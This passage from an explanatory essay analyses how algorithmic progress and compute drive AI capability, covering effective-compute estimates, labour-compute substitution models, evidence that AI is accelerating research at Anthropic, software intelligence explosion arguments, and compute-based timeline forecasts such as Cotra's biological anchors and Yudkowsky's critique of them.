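These savings multiply, so the team compared their logarithms. On this scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. A developer using only 10¹⁶ operations would have gained a factor of about 20 from the same decade of research, less than the factor of 32 from computer performance if it had doubled every two years.

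The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation. All the final experiments ran on eight chips in three days, and the largest model had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. Epoch AI described an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating" across five powers of ten. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might close some of the gap.

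The broader finding is better supported than the number, because the two changes accounted for most of the gains in every variation the team tried. Earlier experiments on speech had also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do.

Small models can still improve a lot at a fixed scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the same researchers, discusses a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under three minutes in 2025 on the same kind of hardware. Some of the speedup came from code that ran faster without doing fewer operations, but contestants also found better training methods.

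### Why one efficiency factor isn't enough

Effective compute is a simple idea only if a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If the factor is 8 for a small model and 350 for a large one, the method's efficiency gain has no single value. It depends on how much compute the developer has and which older method is used for comparison.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only some of their parts for each word. They assumed that these models need half as much compute as ordinary transformers at any scale. If a company trained a larger one every year without changing the design, the measured rate of algorithmic progress would depend on the baseline. It would be about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, and zero relative to ordinary transformers,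 because the models would always be twice as efficient.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) works through a smaller version of the problem with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and better algorithms. It wants to know how much the new algorithms helped.

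It could start with the 2026 model and ask how much compute the old algorithms would need to match it. If the answer is 10²⁶, the gain is:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Or it could train a smaller model with the new algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations, the amount it used in 2025. That model would be worse than the full 2026 model, so the old algorithms would need less compute to match it. If they need 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is:

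(2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5

Both calculations are correct. The 3.3 measures the company's gain from the new algorithms at the scale it now uses. The 2.5 is a better estimate of what the gain would have been if the company's compute had stopped growing in 2025. A forecaster who multiplies the 3.3 by a separate factor for growth in compute can't work out what would happen without that growth by dropping the factor and leaving the 3.3 unchanged.

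Tom Davidson thinks this error is probably small, because he guesses that companies compare each model with a recent one. A year's growth in compute changes the result much less than the growth between 2012 and 2023 does. But the error accumulates. After five years, a 3.3-fold annual gain comes to roughly 400-fold, and a 2.5-fold annual gain to about 100-fold. Only the companies have the data to measure the difference, and Davidson has asked them to publish it.

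### Kaplan's claim about Claude

Anthropic disclosed some of this information in December 2026. Kaplan, the physicist whose 2020 recipe Chinchilla replaced, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As evidence, he cited the 10²⁶ figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. He added that many had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training.

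For comparison, Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest figure for any model. This doesn't show that Anthropic's methods are nine times as efficient, because the Astra figure is an outside estimate, like those that turned out too high for Claude, and Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so its largest may have used more than 10²⁶. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), but he acknowledged that it doesn't know their figures.

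Kaplan's claim and the 2024 study, which found that compute had contributed more than algorithms, seem to conflict but could easily both be right, because the shares of progress depend on how fast compute grows. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and the compute used grows fourfold, compute contributes more. If compute growth then slows to twofold, algorithms contribute more, even though they are improving no faster than before.

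The claim doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues either. They studied pretraining up to 2023 and left out reinforcement learning, which has been responsible for much of the progress since. They argued that the largest gains from algorithms came from methods that need a lot of compute to show their full value, and 10²⁶ operations is thousands of times more than the scale to which they extended their curves. A new method could reduce the compute Anthropic needs by a factor of five at 10²⁶ operations and still be almost useless to a university with 10²⁰.

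There is more tension with Gundlach and colleagues' suggestion that algorithmic progress may slow substantially if training compute stops growing. If Anthropic's models kept improving quickly while their training compute stayed about the same, that would be good evidence against this, at least for a company already working at a very large scale. Before Kaplan's statement, Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms did.

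But a limit of 10²⁶ operations doesn't show that training compute stayed the same, because a company could increase it ninefold, from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵, and remain below the limit. Testing the idea properly would require knowing the training compute of each Claude model and the results of training with its methods at a smaller scale, as in Davidson's second calculation. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can need enormous amounts for experiments even if its finished models take relatively little to train.

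## Whether finding better algorithms takes compute

The model in Moravec's 1998 exchange with Hanson starts with 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer. Their field has a budget of $200 million a year, half of it for the computers. If the field dismisses some researchers and divides their computer budgets among the rest, the remaining researchers need fewer years to reach the 10⁸ MIPS that Moravec thought human-level AI requires.

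| Researchers | Yearly cost of each one's computer | Hardware good enough in | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | Year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | Year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | Year 14 | 140 |

Ten people would have to make all the discoveries with less than 1% of the researcher-years available to the original thousand. Moravec didn't believe they could, because many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also noted that few people would pay $10 million a year to run the result.

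In this model, computers determine when a finished AI could run but don't affect how quickly researchers make discoveries. That is odd, since Moravec believed cheap computing speeds up research by letting people test more methods. Hanson found the model was missing what economists call a "production function", a formula that gives output (here, successful trials) from inputs (researchers and machines). Anyone who had this formula and knew how many trials were needed could work out the best plan.

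### Labour and compute as inputs

Economists now model AI research with production functions whose inputs are usually labour, including work done by AI systems, and R&D compute, which runs the experiments. Experiments take a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used to develop models in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

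Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling labour multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling both doubles the rate. A laboratory that wanted to double its rate of progress without more compute would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

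This formula can complete Moravec's calculation. In every row of his table, the field spends $100 million a year on computers, so only labour changes. Ten researchers would make progress at 0.01^0.55, or about 8%, of the original rate. The best split of the full $200 million would be 55% for researchers and 45% for computers, which is close to the split Moravec started with.

The exponents are only rough guesses. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that spends efficiently will divide its budget in proportion to the exponents, so researchers could estimate them from companies' budgets. But AI companies haven't published budgets in enough detail.

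The two inputs are also becoming harder to separate, because AI systems that do research run on chips too. A company can use the same chips to run models that write more experiments or to run the experiments themselves. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### When one input can't replace the other

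Labour may not be able to make up for every shortage of compute, although Greenblatt's formula implies that enough of it can. If testing each idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, a laboratory with 1,000 chips can test only one idea a week, no matter how many people it hires.

Economists describe inputs like these as poor substitutes. One formula for them is:

rate of progress = constant ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

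In the extreme case, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. The table shows how much progress speeds up under each assumption if labour increases and compute stays the same.

| Increase in labour | Greenblatt's formula | Poor substitutes | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 times | 1.38 times | No change |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 times | No change |
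| 100 times | 12.6 times | 2.2 times | No change |

The first two formulas give almost the same answer when labour doubles but very different answers when it grows 100-fold. Ordinary hiring therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a company suddenly had the equivalent of millions of AI researchers.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to try to estimate how well one substitutes for the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If so, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can run fewer useful experiments each year.

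### Ideas that suit the available machines

Experiments probably have to get bigger if the best ideas work only in large models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes how a team at the University of Chicago tried to sort innovations by whether they need a lot of compute.

The benefits of some algorithms can be hard to see without large models, which take more compute to train. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, seemed to offer little in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory. It became important once models were much larger. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, already sped up training on the small networks of 2016.

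The team tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about a tenth of the usual number of parameters. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Published estimates for the transformer and other compute-dependent advances are higher, at a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and Josephson suggested that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

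The 99% figure is an estimate, because the team tested at only one small scale and relied on published work to judge what happens at larger ones. The team also left out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which often involve smaller models and many experiments.

Josephson also discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer companies were training models at the largest scale. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100 chips at a leading laboratory, far more compute than most researchers can use. Both points seem right, since a company may not need a full-sized training run to test an idea but still needs much more compute than a university has.

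The kind of hardware matters as well as the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but these networks need an enormous number of multiplications at the same time, and ordinary processors did them one after another. Neural networks became popular after researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later, another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

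Hooker worried that it was becoming harder for an idea to succeed if it didn't suit existing hardware. Companies now design chips for the networks that already work well, so an unusual idea has to compete against methods with custom hardware. A new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and few people will fund one for an untested idea.

Her argument implies that an algorithm's poor performance on today's chips is weak evidence against it. This could help explain why nobody has found the efficient, brain-like algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, if such an algorithm needs a different kind of machine. But her argument is hard to test, because we rarely find out how well unsuccessful ideas would have done on hardware designed for them.

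### If compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute would lead companies to train smaller models than expected. If research depends on compute, they would also discover better algorithms more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

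In the model, time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If experimental compute grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate proportional to that rate.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Compute growth then halves on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year. In this model, algorithmic progress also halves on that scale, to about 1.7-fold, so effective compute grows only about 3.5-fold a year and time horizons take 14 months to double instead of seven. A forecaster who expected algorithms to keep improving at the old rate would predict sixfold growth in effective compute.

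Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that each come in several sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the model predicts. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the more disputed link between experimental compute and better algorithms.

The model leaves out labour. Adding human researchers to it makes little difference if their number grows in step with compute, which is plausible when the same budget pays for both. But after a sudden increase in AI labour, labour and compute would no longer grow together, and Whitfill and colleagues say their assumption rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

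### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence of such an increase from an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

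The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimated 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low.

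Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors.

If AI help did double the pace of progress, it must have increased labour by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. If it matters about as much as R&D compute, it has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

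The required increase also grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore put it at roughly tenfold for late 2026. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speedup "very unlikely".

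Cotra's calculation assumes that R&D compute kept growing at its usual rate. Tadepalli thinks it probably grew faster. If AI lets researchers write ten times as many experiments, extra compute to run them becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand R&D compute along with labour. If both rose by the same factor, then under Greenblatt's formula labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying the 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%, so AI labour would explain less than half of the acceleration.

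METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without training a larger final model. But Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do. Because chips were scarce, using more of them for experiments meant serving fewer customers or training smaller models. If R&D compute rose less than labour did, AI's share would be larger.

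Spending figures don't settle the question either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, doubling the pace of progress would require compute to grow sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Anthropic's total spending grew far more slowly than that, but the total includes the cost of serving customers, so R&D compute could have grown faster.

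Tadepalli and METR may also mean different things by "due to AI". If AI made the extra compute worth buying, AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from that compute too. But a company that couldn't get more chips would not have had that part of the acceleration.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's new model, the subject of its October safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), scored above the company's usual trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

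This is what we would expect if writing code isn't the main constraint. However, Google DeepMind may have been using AI less effectively than Anthropic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, also gave AI more credit a month later, calling its help in building new models a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in November 2026.

### Could progress stay fast on fixed hardware?

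Anthropic's compute was growing throughout this period. Forecasters disagree about what would happen if AI did all the research and compute stopped growing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the two sides. Some expect AI systems to find better algorithms, which produce better AI researchers, which find still better algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one year. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Others agree that automation would speed up research but expect harder problems or a lack of compute to stop the process from accelerating.

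Much of the disagreement concerns a number called r, which Davidson defines as:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency doubles each time research inputs double, r is 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest version of the model, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because research inputs grow faster than the problems get harder. For example, if r is 1.25 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next takes 5.2 months and the one after that 4.5. Progress slows down when r is below 1, so with an r of 0.8 the doublings take 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months.

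A threshold of 1 assumes that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold the AI researchers back. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, doubling the number of researchers increases research effort by only 46%, and r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, no value of r is high enough. But better algorithms may make each AI researcher smarter as well as reduce the compute needed to run it, which would lower the threshold.

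Estimates of r are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research inputs had both tripled each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. If efficiency had instead improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same growth in inputs would give an r of about 2.1.

Estimates of r are also uncertain because some new algorithms help more at larger scales, and past efficiency gains came while training compute was growing. In Davidson's invented example, the same algorithms give a 3.3-fold gain at a company's new scale but only a 2.5-fold gain at its old one. If research inputs tripled that year, r is 1.1 using the 3.3-fold gain and 0.83 using the 2.5-fold gain. Davidson thinks the real correction is probably small, but even a small one matters when r is this close to the threshold.

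Cunningham and colleagues also estimated the strength of the feedback loop in September 2026, when people still did much of the research. They calculated that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimated that it actually made research 9% more productive. They added that this effect had been increasing, so the loop could soon become strong enough.

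An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to almost nothing, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where checking the result takes few resources, such as making code run faster. Some of those tasks leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its peak rate can at most double in speed.

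METR's findings give some support to the optimists about fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace of progress if labour and compute were useful only in roughly fixed proportions. That rules out the most extreme bottleneck, unless R&D compute sped up, as Tadepalli suspects. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and says the evidence "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

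METR also saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding is about a company that expected to keep buying chips, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen if hardware were fixed.

Better data could settle much of this. Estimating r requires data on the training compute of recent models, spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and the efficiency of new algorithms at old and new scales. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do and how the company allocates its compute, which would provide some of that data.

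Measuring how well labour can replace compute is harder. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The formulas in the table above predict similar results when inputs double, so an experiment should change the inputs by much more. A team with its usual staff and a tenth of its usual compute would work at 35% of its normal speed under Greenblatt's formula, 20% if labour and compute are poor substitutes, and 10% if they are useful only in fixed proportions.

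## Forecasts built on compute

Few forecasters have good data on how AI research responds to compute. Most of them assume a rate of algorithmic progress, combine it with the growth of compute and calculate a date. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of this kind of model, splits the calculation into how much compute the final training run needs, what an operation costs, how much somebody will spend, and how far better algorithms stretch each operation. The last three multiply:

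effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

### How the inputs affect the date

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ operations, and human-level AI would take 10³⁰ with today's methods. That is a thousandfold gap. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is:

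years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to close a thousandfold gap | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | None | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 6 times | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| None | 6 times | 3.9 | 7.7 |

The last row assumes that algorithms would keep improving sixfold a year even if compute stopped growing, which is doubtful if research depends on experiments.

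If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than the forecaster thought, the wait doubles in every row, as the last column shows. If it is 1,000 times lower, there is enough compute already. Raising the algorithmic gain from threefold to sixfold brings the date forward by only about seven months. Thousandfold errors are quite possible, since published estimates of the brain's computing power alone differ by more than that.

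### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She first asked how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, plus a few years of work on the details. She based six estimates on biology and called them anchors.

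The lowest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. By her estimate, GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

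The highest estimate is the computation done by every animal brain since neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10,000 operations a second. With 10²¹ of these animals alive at a time, that makes 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ in total over about 10¹⁶ seconds. By the same reckoning, seven billion human brains do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second, slightly less than the worms.

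Cotra thought training would probably take far less computation than evolution did. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations, fewer than evolution used in a single second, yet AlphaStar was much more capable than the first animals with neurons. Engineers can also use smaller populations and test directly for the abilities they want.

Three of the other estimates are for a neural network that does 10¹⁶ operations a second, ten times her figure for the brain. They use this formula:

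training compute = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of examples

The horizon is how long the network has to act before the training process can score its performance. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while running a company might have a horizon of years. Cotra's figures imply roughly 10¹³ examples, so training would take 10³¹ operations with a horizon of 100 seconds and about 3 × 10³⁶ with a horizon of one year. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

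The remaining estimate assumes that the network has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte in the human genome. Such a network would need far fewer examples, but Cotra doubted that researchers could design one soon.

| Anchor | Compute with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | About 10²⁷, after the thousandfold increase | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | About 10³¹ | 20% |
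| Genome | More than the short-horizon network | 10% |
| Neural network, medium or long horizon | Up to about 10³⁸ | 45% |
| Evolution | About 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | Higher still | 10% |

Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, because she thought some company would already have trained a transformative model if it took so little computation. Her argument is reasonable for methods that companies already knew, but it doesn't establish the minimum that a better method might need, which is what McCarthy had in mind.

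In her model, each part of the supply side grows exponentially and then levels off. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run rises from about $1 million to as much as 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, until the total reduction reaches a factor of between 10 and 100,000.

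Cotra started from the 16-month halving time in OpenAI's study of AlexNet. She lengthened it because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but cannot yet measure progress on a transformative model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the forecast on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes her saying that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

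Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are dates by which somebody could afford the training run.

The model accounts for ideas in two ways. Small improvements raise algorithmic efficiency at a steady rate, and the choice of anchor depends on how good the methods of 2020 were. The model can't represent a discovery that changes what the required compute depends on. For instance, if somebody found a way to learn long tasks without long training examples, the horizon would no longer belong in the formula. The model also doesn't link research effort to the rate of discovery, so hiring more researchers or automating their work doesn't change the forecast.

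### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson added this link in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He also replaced Cotra's single threshold with a gradual increase in the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do as effective compute grows. His central estimate was that AI able to do all of these tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

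AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms adds to the labour available for research. Its usefulness also attracts investment, which buys more hardware. Effective compute therefore grows faster as AI becomes more capable. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within another year.

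Without this feedback, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years at tenfold growth a year and ten years at 2.5-fold growth, about the rate Davidson's model started with. Most of the speed therefore comes from the feedback, which also moved the median date from Cotra's early 2050s to about 2043.

In Davidson's model, labour and compute produce ideas, and each idea is harder to find than the last. This is more realistic than a fixed rate, but the model treats every idea as an increase in efficiency. It cannot represent a missing insight that holds up progress however much research is done, or a discovery that suddenly makes existing hardware sufficient. The total compute requirement, about 10³⁶ operations with the methods of the time, was also still a guess.

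### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute requirement without using the brain as a reference. Its Direct Approach starts from the loss that no language model can get below, however much compute goes into training it. The closer a model gets to this minimum, the more of its text a judge has to read to tell it from a person's.

Epoch AI reasoned that a model can probably do scientific work if it can write a whole scientific paper that an expert can't distinguish from a real one. It therefore estimated how long a text a model must be able to write without being detected, and used a scaling law to find the compute needed.

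A typical paper, for example, is about 5,600 tokens long. Epoch AI guessed that people need about 53 times as much text as a perfect judge to detect the model, so a perfect judge would need about 106 tokens. If detection means odds of 100 to 1, the model's loss has to be within about 0.044 of the minimum. As a rough estimate, reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10²⁸ operations under the scaling law Epoch AI used.

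This figure is very sensitive to the guesses. In the same scaling law, getting ten times closer to the minimum takes about 3 million times as much compute. Making the text ten times as long therefore multiplies the requirement by about 3 million, and assuming judges are ten times slower divides it by the same factor. Epoch AI assumed that judges are between about 10 and 290 times slower than a perfect judge, and the requirement changes by a factor of around 4 billion across that range. The forecasters took the range from an internal poll and called it perhaps their most subjective input.

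They then lowered the whole estimate somewhat, because somebody might find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating people's writing. They combined the estimate with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and got a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. They took the algorithmic trend from image recognition, adjusted it using another poll and capped it.

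Epoch AI warned that these results came from extrapolation and were not its overall opinion. Its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a more cautious forecast, with a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

The Direct Approach has the advantage of using data from real AI systems. But it assumes that an AI would do a job by imitating text about it. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems without making its writing harder to tell from a person's, and the Direct Approach can count this only as a general gain in efficiency. The scaling law also comes from ordinary internet text, so it may not apply to scientific papers.

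### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) thought Cotra's whole method was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he wrote imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others who had used biology to predict AI. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third.

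The brain provides one data point, the computing power that evolution's design needs. Yudkowsky compared using this figure to estimate what AI needs with using the brain's energy consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky expected that the estimate based on computing power would look just as absurd if we understood how each uses computation.

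The objection also applies to Cotra's more elaborate estimates. Moravec had counted the operations needed to run a brain, other forecasters counted those needed to evolve one, and Cotra counted those needed to train a network of about the brain's size. Each corrected an earlier mistake, but Yudkowsky thought they all estimated the computation needed for a method that the builders of human-level AI would not use, so averaging them would not help.

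He also tested Cotra's algorithmic rate against history. If the compute needed halves every two to three years, methods should have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers could then have matched any 2021 AI system using 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute. That is very implausible, because in 2006 nobody knew how to train networks with many layers well, and larger networks often did no better. Later work by Gundlach and colleagues supports Yudkowsky on this point, with a rough estimate of a 350-fold efficiency gain from the transformer alone.

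Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show whether a forecast is too early or too late. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character points out that if a brain-sized network would work, Cotra's figure is an upper limit, and better methods can only bring the date forward. If it wouldn't work, the figure might be too low. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". He separated his claim that the estimate was nearly worthless from his belief that AI would arrive sooner than it implied.

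### Replies to Yudkowsky

Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, by Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's method but argues that the anchors are useful for setting limits. The evolution estimate is the clearest example. If evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, it would be surprising for engineers to need much more computation than evolution used.

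Even this limit depends on assumptions. Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in, and she assumed that researchers would have suitable environments for training. The limit is also too high to help anyone plan, since effective compute growing tenfold a year would take 14 years to get from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹.

A second reply is that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown far more than research labour. If the outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, training it took about 2 billion times as many operations as training AlexNet did 14 years earlier. The number of AI researchers can't have grown by anything like that much. If large changes in inputs are needed to explain large changes in capability, compute is the obvious candidate.

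The weakness of this argument is that researchers keep adding to what people know even when their number stays the same. Suppose a team stays at ten researchers, each of whom finds one improvement a year, and each improvement makes training 10% more efficient. After ten years they have made 100 improvements, and training is almost 14,000 times as efficient. Slow growth in labour therefore doesn't imply slow growth in algorithmic efficiency. The argument is stronger if new ideas quickly become harder to find, because a constant team then makes less and less progress.

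Epoch AI's article offers a different reason to give compute priority. In chess, satisfiability and integer programming, algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware. This would be an odd coincidence if algorithms came purely from theoretical insight, but it would make sense if faster computers let researchers test more ideas or made existing ideas practical. Epoch AI calls this explanation speculative and recommends adopting it only tentatively. Even if it is true and compute is a good guide to the rate of progress, the amount of compute needed for human-level AI could remain unknown, which was Yudkowsky's main complaint.

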